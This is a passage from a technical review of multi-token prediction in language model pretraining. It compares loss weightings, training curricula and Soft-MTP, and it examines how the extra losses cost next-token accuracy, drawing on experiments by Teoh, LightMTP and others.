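A better argument for giving distant tokens less weight is that they are harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that pretraining loss was higher for each head that predicted a more distant token. When a text could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the gradients for the second token push toward "York" in one example and "Angeles" in another, which adds noise to the trunk's updates.

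Another argument is that ordinary generation uses only the next-token prediction, so the other losses are useful only if they improve the shared parameters.

Drafting uses later predictions less often the further ahead they are. Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four DeepSeek-style modules and tested it on English-language exam questions. The main model accepted 82% of the first drafts, 67% of the second, 54% of the third and 45% of the fourth. Each figure is roughly four fifths of the one before, so geometric weights with γ = 0.8 would match how often each draft gets used. These weights might not train the best drafter, though.

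A steep discount, however, puts most of the extra weight on offset 2, the extra task most similar to ordinary next-token prediction. Qi and colleagues wanted to stop their model from relying too much on local patterns, such as "York" following "New". If the purpose is to make the trunk represent the more distant future, distant tokens need enough weight to affect it.

### Changing the weights during training

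A schedule can also favor some offsets by training on them for longer. Aynetdinov and Akbik tested two such schedules, which they call curricula. With four heads, the forward curriculum trains on the next token alone for the first quarter of training and adds one more offset in each later quarter. The reverse curriculum starts with all four offsets and drops the most distant one in each later quarter, so it ends with ordinary next-token training. The forward curriculum was based on the idea that predicting several tokens is too difficult for small models at the start of training. The reverse curriculum tests whether predicting several tokens early in training makes the final model better at next-token prediction.

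Averaged over training, both curricula weight the four offsets at 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both therefore apply the same linear discount and differ only in when each loss is active.

Aynetdinov and Akbik trained models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters on MiniPile, a collection of a million documents. Some models read ordinary tokens and have heads with one transformer layer each, while others read single bytes and have linear heads. The table gives next-token bits per byte on test documents, where lower is better. "Static" means all offsets were active throughout training.

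| Model | Next-token only | Static | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2 tokens | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 1.3 billion, 4 tokens | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 3 billion, 4 tokens | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 1.3 billion, 4 bytes | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 3 billion, 4 bytes | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

The reverse curriculum beat static training in every row. The forward curriculum helped only when the model predicted four ordinary tokens, so these results give limited support for starting with the easier task. On bytes, the reverse curriculum did slightly better than ordinary training. Aynetdinov and Akbik suggest that it is easier to predict several bytes at a time because each carries less information. Their tokens averaged about 3.5 bytes, so four bytes are only a little longer than an average token.

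Part of the reverse curriculum's advantage may come from training only on the next token in its final quarter, since next-token prediction is what the test measures. The static and forward models finish training with all four losses active.

The reverse curriculum removes the benefit for drafting. With the 3-billion-parameter model and four ordinary tokens, the main model accepted almost none of the extra heads' drafts, probably because a head stops learning when its loss is dropped while the trunk beneath it keeps changing. With the forward curriculum, drafting saved nearly as many passes as with static training.

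Aynetdinov and Akbik also compared the models' continuations of test documents with the real ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model with four transformer heads, the score for similarity in meaning was 43.2 with static training, 43.8 with the forward curriculum and 45.5 with the reverse one, against 45.9 for ordinary training. Their scores are mixed on whether the reverse curriculum produces better text than ordinary training. They say in the results section that it doesn't, but in the conclusion that it does.

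They recommend the forward curriculum as the best compromise, but their larger experiment weakens the case for it. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and measured perplexity on MiniPile. Perplexity was 47 with ordinary training, 50 with the reverse curriculum and 57 with both the forward curriculum and static training. The forward model's text scored slightly better than the static model's on most measures, but the forward model was no longer better at next-token prediction.

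In a follow-up, *Babies Learn to Look Ahead*, Aynetdinov and Akbik tried the same schedules on a model with only 130 million parameters. They trained it for ten passes over 10 million words, with a horizon of two tokens. Both curricula switched between one and two predicted tokens halfway through. The averages below cover seven tests, given without further training, of skills that include grammar, keeping track of objects and predicting how long people look at each word.

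| Vocabulary | Next-token only | Static | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 37.1 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 36.1 | 38.0 | 35.8 | 37.5 |

Most of the gain came from two tests. With the larger vocabulary, the reverse curriculum raised accuracy from 13.7% to 18.6% on tracking objects and from 59.5% to 66.0% on forming nouns from invented adjectives. Accuracy on the main grammar test fell slightly, from 62.2% to 61.9%. After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the four kinds of model all averaged between 63.5 and 63.9.

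The order mattered here too, since the forward curriculum ranked last with both vocabularies. Scores on the two tests with the largest gains dropped sharply after the first pass through the data, and training on two tokens from the start slowed the decline. Aynetdinov and Akbik conclude that the extra loss reduces overfitting to repeated text. This explanation would not apply to their larger models, which were trained on their text only once.

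DeepSeek-V3's schedule lowers λ over training, as the reverse curriculum does, but it goes from 0.3 to 0.1 instead of to zero. The drop came just as the learning rate began to fall, so the next-token loss had its largest share of the weight during the final, finer adjustments. Because the extra loss never disappeared, the module could keep adapting to the trunk. DeepSeek also used a version of Adam, so the lower weight should hardly have slowed the module's learning. This may help explain why the main model still accepted most of the module's drafts. However, DeepSeek's ablation compares models with and without the module, so it doesn't show whether the schedule beats a constant λ.

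### How large should λ be?

Teoh compared λ values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 in models with 332 million parameters, each trained on 7.3 billion tokens with three extra predictions. The next token's share of the weight ranged from 80% at the lowest value to 50% at the highest. Lowering λ improved next-token loss but worsened the loss on later tokens, so the choice depends on how much a developer cares about drafting and any benefits of looking ahead.

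Adjusting λ raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other, but a modified loss that Teoh calls Soft-MTP did better than the standard loss on both at every value of λ. The standard loss trains the module to predict the token that actually came next in the text. Soft-MTP trains the module and the trunk to match the main model's own prediction for the same place, made later when all the preceding tokens are available.

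Teoh also varied the horizon from three to eight extra tokens at λ = 1.0, and Soft-MTP again did better on both measures at every horizon. Each extra loss had a weight of 1/3 at the shortest horizon and 1/8 at the longest, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of predicting further ahead. The average later-token loss also can't be compared across horizons, because longer horizons include harder predictions.

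Teoh's main experiments used λ = 1.0 throughout, more than three times DeepSeek-V3's starting value, so the next-token losses from standard MTP were probably larger than DeepSeek's weights would have caused.

Some developers now give distant tokens no weight when training the trunk. Zhao and colleagues first train four heads together with the main model, then copy these heads to create more and train only the new ones. Going from 4 heads to 16 made generation a further 35% faster without changing the main model's predictions. According to Teoh, DeepSeek dropped MTP from the pretraining of V4.1-Flash and trained a separate drafter afterward. Teoh considers it an open question how well such drafters work with a model that was never trained to predict beyond the next token.

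### Does the shape of the discount matter?

There is little direct evidence on whether equal, harmonic or geometric weights work best. Qi and colleagues changed the horizon and γ together, Teoh varied the total weight, and Aynetdinov and Akbik varied the timing. A clean comparison would keep the design, the horizon, λ and the schedule fixed, and change only how λ is divided among the extra offsets. With $n = 4$ and λ = 1, the weights would be:

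| Shape | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

These differences are small compared with the differences in λ between published models. λ was 0.1 late in DeepSeek-V3's training, but 7 in the byte models that Aynetdinov and Akbik trained on eight equally weighted predictions. With $n = 2$, as in DeepSeek-V3 and ProphetNet's main experiments, there is only one extra loss, so there is no shape to choose.

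How the extra weight is divided among offsets matters more at long horizons. With $n = 8$, an even division gives offset 8 a seventh of the extra weight, while geometric decay with γ = 0.5 gives it less than 1% and gives offsets 2 to 5 about 94%. With this decay, the last few heads would have almost no influence on the trunk but would take as much computation to train as the others.

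## How much next-token accuracy is lost?

Two studies from October 2026 compared the next-token predictions of models trained with and without MTP. Both used three extra tokens and λ = 1. Teoh found that MTP raised perplexity by 3% in models of around a billion parameters. *LightMTP* tested three designs and reports accuracy losses ranging from similar to much larger.

### The cost at four model sizes

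Teoh trained Llama-style decoders at four sizes, all with 36 layers and differing only in width. At each size, one model learned to predict only the next token, and another also had three DeepSeek-style modules on top of the full trunk to predict later tokens, so the path to the next-token prediction was the same in both. Every model was trained on about 31.5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

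The natural logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities is the difference in average loss per token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the smallest models, the difference is ln(15.98/15.23), or about 0.048 nats.

| Parameters | NTP perplexity | MTP perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 0.048 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 0.040 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 0.034 |
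| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 0.030 |

MTP raises the loss by less in larger models, but each increase in size also lowers the loss by less. Going from 689 million to 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss of the NTP models by 0.079 nats, and MTP cancelled 0.030 nats of that gain. The penalty does not shrink with size when it is measured by how much smaller an NTP model could be and still match the MTP model's loss. Estimated by interpolating between the NTP models, the matching model would be about 16% smaller at 332 million parameters, 17% smaller at 689 million and 18% smaller at 1.2 billion.

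The models in the table also differ in training tokens per parameter, as well as in size. All were trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 190 tokens per parameter and the largest only 27. Teoh reports no repeated runs, so the steady trend across four sizes is better evidence than the gap at any single size.

Results on other text are less regular. On WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, the rise in perplexity shrank from 6.5% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, perplexity rose most for the largest model, by 5.9%, compared with 2.0%, 3.8% and 2.7% for the three smaller models, in order of increasing size.

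Longer training doesn't seem to eliminate the drop in accuracy. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, about three times as much text. Perplexity was 10.52 with ordinary training, 10.90 with a parallel head for one extra token and 11.00 with heads for two. The extra heads therefore raised loss by 0.035 and 0.045 nats. The design by Ahn and colleagues, which makes the extra predictions rely on a single trunk state, raised it more, by 0.052 nats with one extra token and 0.061 with two.

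### Three designs, with repeated runs

*LightMTP* compares several designs at one main size, with 24 layers and 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and also trains its models on FineWeb-Edu. It repeats each run with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters, using five seeds for NTP and three for everything else.

The Meta-style models give each extra offset its own transformer layer, as Gloeckle and colleagues did. The linear-head models have only a separate output matrix for each extra offset. The DeepSeek-style models have three modules in sequence, as in Teoh's study.

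The ± values in the table are standard deviations across seeds. CORE is the average score on 22 tests of knowledge, common sense, reading and symbolic reasoning, adjusted for the score expected from random guessing.

| Training | Byte-level perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 1.683 ± 0.001 | 16.00 ± 0.72 | 43.59 ± 0.85 | 40.43 ± 0.68 |
| Meta-style | 1.712 ± 0.003 | 18.66 ± 0.84 | 42.14 ± 0.91 | 39.31 ± 0.69 |
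| Linear heads | 1.698 ± 0.001 | 18.13 ± 0.48 | 42.84 ± 0.70 | 39.89 ± 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-style | 1.762 ± 0.038 | 31.49 ± 11.42 | 35.68 ± 4.28 | 35.81 ± 2.60 |

Byte-level perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the bits per byte, so it is much lower than Teoh's per-token perplexity. When the perplexities are converted back to bits per byte, NTP scored 0.751. Linear heads added 0.013, Meta-style heads 0.025 and DeepSeek-style modules 0.066. All three increases are smaller than the 0.10 increase for Aynetdinov and Akbik's 1.3-billion-parameter model with four equally weighted tokens.

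If a token averages four bytes, the three increases are roughly 0.035, 0.07 and 0.18 nats per token. The DeepSeek-style figure is about six times what Teoh measured at a similar size with the same kind of module, the same number of extra tokens and the same λ.

The DeepSeek-style runs also varied far more than the others. If two of the three went equally well and the third went badly, the reported mean and spread imply a byte-level perplexity of about 1.74 for the two good runs, which is still worse than the Meta-style average. So one bad run can't explain the whole gap, but the average is a poor guide to how much next-token accuracy the design loses when training goes smoothly.

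Several differences between the studies could have contributed. The DeepSeek-style models in *LightMTP* were trained on about 10 billion tokens, a third as many as Teoh's, and their modules could attend to only 1,024 tokens of a 2,048-token context. Teoh also clipped large gradients, while *LightMTP* did not. Neither study tests which of these differences matters. Both used a higher λ than DeepSeek-V3, so they don't measure how much next-token accuracy is lost with its recipe.

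For the Meta-style and linear heads, the differences in byte-level perplexity are at least roughly ten times the spread between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The test scores separate the models less clearly. Linear heads scored below NTP on CORE and on LAMBADA accuracy, but by less than one NTP standard deviation.

### What the hidden state contains

The researchers also examined what MTP changes inside the model, using linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular piece of information from a model's hidden state. The test works as follows:

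1. Freeze the trained model and run it on text that it has not seen.
2. Record the final hidden state at up to two million positions.
3. For each offset $k$ from 1 to 20, use 80% of the positions to train a linear classifier that predicts the token at $t+k$ from the hidden state at $t$.
4. On the remaining 20%, measure how often the classifier's top choice is correct.

A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, so it finds information that the model has already put in a simple form. If the probe for offset 2 often picks "York" after "She flew to", the hidden state contains a fairly direct sign of the word two places ahead.

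MTP generally made later tokens easier to read from the hidden state and the next token harder. The Meta-style and DeepSeek-style models lost the most at offset 1. The linear-head model gained the most at offsets 2 to 5, but its gains faded further out, and from offset 12 onward its probes did worse than those for NTP. Its training covered offsets up to 4, so it seems to have learned to represent nearby future tokens without representing future tokens better in general. The test also favors this model, because its heads are linear classifiers that read the same hidden state as the probes.

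Teoh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic short stories. MTP with either one or eight extra tokens made the next token harder to read from the hidden state. Probes on the MTP models also fell further behind those on the NTP models as the offset grew.

*LightMTP* condenses the trade-off into a ratio called anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\Delta \text{bpb}_{k=1}}{\Delta \text{Acc}_{k>1}}$$

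The ratio divides the increase in next-token bits per byte over NTP by the gain over NTP in the probes' accuracy on later tokens, summed over offsets up to 10 in the main comparison. If a method added 0.02 bits per byte and its probes gained 10 percentage points in total, the ratio would be 0.002 bits per byte for each point gained.

Linear heads had the lowest anticipation cost of the three MTP designs. DeepSeek-style modules had about a hundred times the anticipation cost of the lowest-cost variant of LightMTP's own method, which predicts hidden states instead of tokens.

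The ratio can mislead when the gain in the denominator is small. The researchers also tested a method that predicts a single vector summarizing the rest of the text. It raised byte-level perplexity only from 1.683 to 1.685, yet its anticipation cost was of the same order as that of the DeepSeek-style modules, presumably because its probes gained so little. A developer who mainly wants to protect next-token accuracy would rank the two methods very differently. The ratio also counts every later token equally, whether or not predicting it early would help the model write.

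### What makes a comparison fair?

MTP adds parameters and computation, so an MTP model can't match an ordinary one in every other respect. Gloeckle and colleagues removed trunk layers to offset the extra heads. To see whether this mattered, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with its full trunk, and so three more layers in total. Its scores on two programming benchmarks were within 1.6 percentage points of the trimmed model's, some higher and some lower. They don't report perplexity for this comparison, though, and removing three layers could matter more in a smaller model.

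Teoh and *LightMTP* instead add the heads on top of a full trunk. (In *LightMTP*'s Meta-style models, the next-token prediction comes straight from the trunk's output, without the extra transformer layer that Gloeckle and colleagues give it.) The MTP models have more parameters than the NTP models during training, but they use the same number to predict the next token. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in next-token accuracy to the extra losses, provided that both models are trained on the same text.

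*LightMTP* trained each model on 12 tokens per parameter, counting the extra heads but not the input embeddings. As a result, the Meta-style models trained on 11.6% more text than the NTP models, the DeepSeek-style models on 13.6% more and the linear-head models on 20.7% more. All three still predicted the next token less accurately than the NTP models, so the loss in accuracy at equal training length is probably larger than the table shows.

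The same rule can make MTP look beneficial. In a version of the experiment with 12-layer models, the extra heads were large relative to the rest of the network, and the linear-head models were trained on 68.6% more text than the NTP models. The MTP models did better than the NTP models at this size, but the researchers think the extra text is the most likely reason.

Teoh's models were all trained on the same amount of text, but MTP took 26% more computation at the largest size. With that much computation, the NTP model could have been trained on nearly 40 billion tokens instead of 31.5 billion. In *LightMTP*, each of the three MTP designs took 37 to 38 GPU-hours to train, compared with 24.5 for NTP. A developer with a fixed computing budget would therefore give up more next-token accuracy than either study reports. Teoh's comparison is more relevant to a developer who is short of text rather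 than computing power.

### What does 0.03 nats mean for generated text?

An increase of 0.03 nats in next-token loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 3%, for example from 50% to 48.5%. If every prediction changed by this much, few readers would notice a difference in the output.

But the same average could come from a large loss on a few tokens. In a passage of 100 tokens, 99 predictions might stay the same while the correct token at the remaining place became 20 times less likely. This would add about 3 nats at that place, or 0.03 per token on average. It would hardly matter if the model was choosing between "large" and "big", but if the token was a digit in a calculation, the answer could be wrong. Neither study reports which kinds of token account for the added loss.

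MTP can raise perplexity on ordinary text while improving predictions that depend heavily on context. In Teoh and colleagues' experiment, training a model to predict two extra tokens raised its perplexity on FineWeb-Edu but lowered it on LAMBADA, from 20.26 to 18.34. LAMBADA's final words are hard to guess without the wider passage, so the model might have been using distant context better. However, MTP made LAMBADA perplexity worse in Teoh's later experiment and in *LightMTP*. After further training, Teoh's 1.2-billion-parameter MTP model did better than its NTP counterpart on programming tests despite its higher perplexity, but its mathematics results were mixed.

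Two models can be equally good at choosing the next token and still generate sequences of different quality. Teoh and colleagues trained next-token prediction (NTP) and multi-token prediction (MTP) models on routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Given the start of a correct route, both models chose a legal next turn 100% of the time. The researchers then had the models generate routes between new pairs of places, replacing 75% of their choices with random legal turns. The NTP model still produced a valid route 85% of the time, and the MTP model 95%.

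Teoh and colleagues still consider next-token accuracy worth preserving. They cite earlier studies in which larger models with lower pretraining perplexity also tended to do better on other tasks, including after fine-tuning.

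## Why does next-token prediction get worse?

In principle, predicting more tokens need not make next-token prediction any worse. Write $\pi$ for the true distribution of the token at some offset, given the text so far, and $P$ for the model's prediction. The average cross-entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(x)] = H(\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ depends only on the text. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when the two match. Each loss is therefore lowest when the prediction for its offset matches the true distribution, and a weighted sum of the losses is lowest when all the predictions match. In the two-city example, changing the weight of the loss on "York" doesn't change the best next-token prediction after "She flew to".

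The argument depends on a network large enough to make all the predictions correctly at once, unlimited training text, and training that reaches the minimum. In practice, the trunk may lack the capacity for all the predictions, the losses may pull shared parameters in different directions, and the extra losses may add noise that training never averages out.

### When the trunk lacks room

Suppose the trunk's state at some position has room for only one of two facts about the text. A fact about grammar would lower the next-token loss by 0.2 nats, and a fact about the topic would lower the loss two tokens ahead by 0.5 nats. If the loss two tokens ahead has a weight of 0.3, the topic fact lowers the total training loss by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 nats. This is less than 0.2, so training keeps the grammar fact. At any weight above 0.4, training keeps the topic fact instead. With a weight of 0.5, for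 example, the total loss is 0.05 nats lower than if the state had kept the grammar fact, but the next-token loss is 0.2 nats higher.

A longer horizon can change the outcome even when each weight is small, because the reductions in loss add up. If the topic lowered the loss by 0.25 nats at each of three later offsets, each with a weight of 1/3, the total weighted reduction would again be 0.25 nats.

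This exchange may not improve ordinary generation. A transformer can use attention to read the topic from the earlier text again at the next position, where it is needed to predict the next token. Storing the topic early helps only if the model can't compute it in time at that later position, for example because the computation takes too many layers.

Wu and colleagues tested how much ordinary training encourages such early storage by blocking the gradients that run from later positions to earlier ones. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that a normally trained model computes features early for later use. On ordinary language, their results fit better with the simpler explanation that the features most useful for predicting the next token are also the ones later positions need. Early computation was more common in larger models. If small models gain little from preparing for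 later tokens, MTP makes them spend capacity on preparation that next-token training would mostly leave out.

Probes in *LightMTP* found later tokens easier to read from the hidden state and the next token harder, as would happen if the state had too little room for both. Adding a penalty that keeps the hidden states at different positions distinct fits this explanation too. It made later tokens easier still to read, but raised byte-level perplexity from 1.683 to 1.689 in one version of the method and from 1.684 to 1.694 in another. Even without the penalty, though, the first version made later tokens easier to read than NTP did, at the same perplexity. A state can evidently hold some information about later tokens without measurably raising perplexity, so a lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

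### A trunk specialized for the next token

Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, studied what happens when a model that already predicts the next token has to also learn to predict the one after it. They replaced the last layer of Pythia models, which had 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with two heads, one for each token, and fine-tuned the models to translate German into English.

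For comparison, they calculated second-token predictions from a model fine-tuned only on the next token. They ran the model again after each plausible next token, until those tokens covered 99% of the probability, and averaged the results. This is slow but doesn't require a second head. The table gives the percentage of tokens that were among the top five predicted. "Frozen" means only the heads were trained, and "joint" means they were trained together with small adjustments to the trunk.

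| Parameters | Next token, frozen | Next token, joint | Second token, frozen | Second token, joint | Second token, by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 79.8 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 68.2 |
| 1 billion | 81.6 | 81.2 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 73.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 84.5 | 82.5 | 57.3 | 60.8 | 76.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 85.6 | 82.8 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

The averaging results show that the models can predict the second token fairly well if they are run again. A head on the frozen trunk does much worse, so a single hidden state does not hold that prediction in a form the head can easily use. To find out why, Mehra and colleagues applied the final output layer to the states of earlier layers. In the larger models, the resulting predictions were already close to the final next-token prediction well before the last layer. The researchers infer that the later layers have probably discarded information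 a second-token head would need.

Joint training improved second-token predictions at every size, but next-token accuracy fell. The trunk had more adjustable parameters than in the frozen models, so a shortage of them can't explain the fall. Each score comes from only 1,000 predictions (the last 20 tokens of 50 translations). The 0.4-point fall at 1 billion parameters is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but the fall at 410 million is 5.6 points.

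Part of the loss in accuracy seems to come from how training starts. The second head begins with random weights, so its first gradients are of little use for training the trunk. When the researchers trained the heads on the frozen trunk before joint training, next-token accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher at three of the four sizes, but the heads also got an extra pass through the data.

Mehra and colleagues also gave each head a learned mixture of all the layers, to recover information from before the trunk had specialized. This raised second-token accuracy at three of the four model sizes compared with the same training without the mixture, but accuracy remained far below that of the averaging method. These experiments only briefly adapted finished models. A model trained on several offsets from the start might organize its layers differently, and Mehra and colleagues expect full MTP pretraining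 to give the best results.

### Two parts of the extra gradient

The extra losses can add noise to the trunk's training even when the trunk has enough capacity. Teoh isolates this noise by comparing two predictions of the same token. After "She flew to", DeepSeek's first module receives "New" and predicts the word that follows it. The main model predicts the same word one position later, when it reads "New" using the full trunk.

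Let $p$ be the module's probabilities, $q$ the main model's, and $y$ a vector with 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for every other token. If $h$ is the module's hidden state and $W$ is the shared output matrix, the module's scores are $Wh$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is $p - y$, so its gradient with respect to $h$ is $W^\top(p-y)$. Subtracting and adding $q$ splits this into two parts:

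$$W^\top(p-y) = \underbrace{W^\top(p-q)}_{\text{distillation}} + \underbrace{W^\top(q-y)}_{\text{residual}}$$

The distillation part is the gradient of the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, with $q$ held fixed. To see this, write the divergence as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -H(q) - \sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the module. The second is cross-entropy with $q$ as the target, so its gradient has $q$ in place of the actual token $y$. This gradient trains the module to imitate the main model's later prediction. The residual is the same gradient that the next-token loss produces one position later, but standard MTP also sends it through the module into the trunk's earlier states.

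Suppose that after "New", the main model gives "York" 60% and "Orleans" 40%, which matches how often each city follows, while the module gives them 80% and 20%. The table shows the gradient on the module's score for "York". A positive number means that training lowers the score.

| Next word in the text | Total | Distillation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "York" (60% of the time) | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
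| "Orleans" (40% of the time) | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The module gives "York" too high a probability. The distillation part of the gradient lowers the score for "York" every time, while the total gradient lowers it only on average and raises it whenever the target token is "York". The residual causes all of this variation and contributes nothing to the average.

In practice the main model is not exactly right, so the residual also contains some information. With $\pi$ for the true distribution of the token given all the preceding text,

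$$q - y = (q-\pi) + (\pi-y)$$

The first difference is the main model's error, which shrinks as models improve. The second is sampling noise, which comes from learning from one actual token at a time and does not shrink. Teoh therefore expects the residual to become noisier in larger models.

The algebra also applies to parallel heads, but the distillation part is less steady. A parallel head doesn't receive the next word as input, while the main model's later prediction depends on whether that word is "New" or "Los". The target $q$ therefore changes between examples even when the head's input is the same.

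### How noisy is the residual?

Teoh measured both parts on saved models from different stages of training, using 256 batches of four text sequences each. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance around that average:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}$$

The residual's ratio was 4.1 times lower than the distillation part's in the model with 167 million parameters, and 4.6 times lower in the one with 1.2 billion. The difference grew with model size, as expected, but only slightly.

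The residual also made up about 80% of the extra losses' gradient in the trunk at every size. This share is the residual's dot product with the total gradient, divided by the total's squared length, so the two parts' shares add up to one. But the models were trained on 256 sequences per step, 64 times as many as in the measurement batches. Averaging over more text reduces noise relative to signal, so the residual's share was probably smaller in training. This does not affect the comparison of signal-to-noise ratios, because a larger batch improves both by the same factor.

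To test whether the residual harms next-token prediction, Teoh moved the trunk's hidden states one step along each part of the gradient and recalculated the next-token loss with the output layer frozen. Throughout training and at all four sizes, a step along the distillation part lowered the loss and a step along the residual raised it.

Teoh interprets this as the residual working against next-token learning. However, noise with no consistent direction could give the same result. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so random changes that average to zero still raise the average loss. Comparing the results with random steps of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the test includes only the two parts of the gradient. As Teoh acknowledges, the test also changes the hidden states directly, whereas real training changes parameters through an optimizer.

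### Removing the residual

Soft-MTP, Teoh's modified loss, removes the residual from the gradient that reaches the modules and the trunk. It uses the fact that the next-token loss already computes the same quantity at the later position. Write $h^{(j)}_t$ for module $j$'s state at position $t$, and $h^{(0)}_{t+j}$ for the trunk's state at the position where the main model predicts the same token. Leaving out the loss weights, Soft-MTP replaces the trunk's state in the next-token loss with

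$$\tilde h_{t+j} = h^{(0)}_{t+j} + \text{sg}\big(h^{(j)}_t\big) - h^{(j)}_t$$

where sg (stop-gradient) tells the software to treat a value as a constant when it computes gradients. The last two terms cancel, so the model's predictions and its next-token loss don't change. In the gradient calculation, however, only the term with the minus sign counts. It sends $-W^\top(q-y)$ to the module's state, which exactly cancels the residual. The shared output layer still learns from the actual tokens at every offset.

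Soft-MTP changes only one line of code per module, and its training speed was within 0.07% of standard MTP's. Teoh also tried KL-MTP, which calculates the KL divergence directly. KL-MTP trained 5.6% more slowly than standard MTP and needed 21 gigabytes more memory than Soft-MTP when both used memory-saving software.

If the residual causes part of the rise in next-token loss, removing it should reverse that part. The table shows how much higher each method's loss on FineWeb-Edu was than NTP's, calculated from Teoh's perplexities.

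| Parameters | Added loss with MTP (nats) | Added loss with Soft-MTP (nats) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 0.048 | 0.046 | 4% |
| 332 million | 0.040 | 0.036 | 9% |
| 689 million | 0.034 | 0.024 | 28% |
| 1.2 billion | 0.030 | 0.016 | 47% |

Standard MTP adds less loss in larger models, even though the residual becomes slightly noisier. These can both happen if the added loss has more than one cause. The part that Soft-MTP removes grows from 0.002 to 0.014 nats with model size, while the part that remains falls from 0.046 to 0.016 nats. Limited trunk capacity would explain the remaining part well, because larger models have more capacity.

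However, the recovered share does not directly measure the harm done by noise, because Soft-MTP also removes the useful part of the residual, which corrects the main model's errors. Those errors are large in a small model, so imitating the main model does more harm there and may cancel much of the benefit of less noise. The results on later tokens fit this explanation, since Soft-MTP predicted them better than standard MTP only in models with at least 689 million parameters.

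The smallest recovery could also be chance. Teoh reports only one run per setting, and the spread between seeds in *LightMTP*'s repeated NTP runs was roughly 0.002 nats per token, assuming a token averages four bytes. The recovery at 1.2 billion parameters is several times larger than that spread. At that size, KL-MTP, which also sends only the distillation part to the trunk, reached the same perplexity as Soft-MTP. This makes it more likely that the recovery came from removing the residual.

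On some other texts, Soft-MTP fully recovered what MTP had lost. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity on WikiText was 17.50 with NTP, 18.16 with MTP and 17.49 with Soft-MTP. On LAMBADA it was 14.16, 15.00 and 14.07, respectively. At the two smallest sizes, however, Soft-MTP did worse than standard MTP on LAMBADA.

Soft-MTP also improved average accuracy on eight tests, most of them multiple-choice, with no further training before the tests. At 1.2 billion parameters, it scored 57.3%, compared with 56.8% for both MTP and NTP. With Soft-MTP, the main model accepted about 2% more drafted tokens than with standard MTP.

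Teoh then removed the modules from the largest models and fine-tuned those models on mathematics or code with the next-token loss alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts passed the tests.

| Test after fine-tuning | NTP | MTP | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
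| HumanEval, 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |

Soft-MTP solved only five more HumanEval problems than standard MTP, and only one more MATH-500 problem than NTP. Still, it beat standard MTP fairly consistently, on seven of the eight measures that Teoh reports for mathematics and code.

The experiments stop at 1.2 billion parameters, so extending the trend to the largest models would be a guess. The larger models in the series also saw fewer training tokens per parameter, so the recovery may grow partly because of this shorter relative training as well as model size. With weights as small as DeepSeek's, the residual would affect the trunk less, and Soft-MTP would have less to recover.

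### What happens to the output layer

All the predictions share the output matrix, so the extra losses can change how the model turns its states into next-token scores. Teoh measured this matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in the hidden state that it makes substantial use of. (The calculation includes the scaling applied to the state just before the output layer.)

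| Training | Effective rank | Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 496 | 10.57 |
| Soft-MTP | 437 | 10.74 |
| KL-MTP | 321 | 10.74 |
| MTP | 131 | 10.89 |

Standard MTP cut the effective rank to about a quarter of its value under NTP, and Soft-MTP restored most of it. Both methods train the output layer on actual tokens and differ only in the gradient that reaches the modules and trunk. The residual must therefore affect the output layer indirectly, by changing the states that layer receives.

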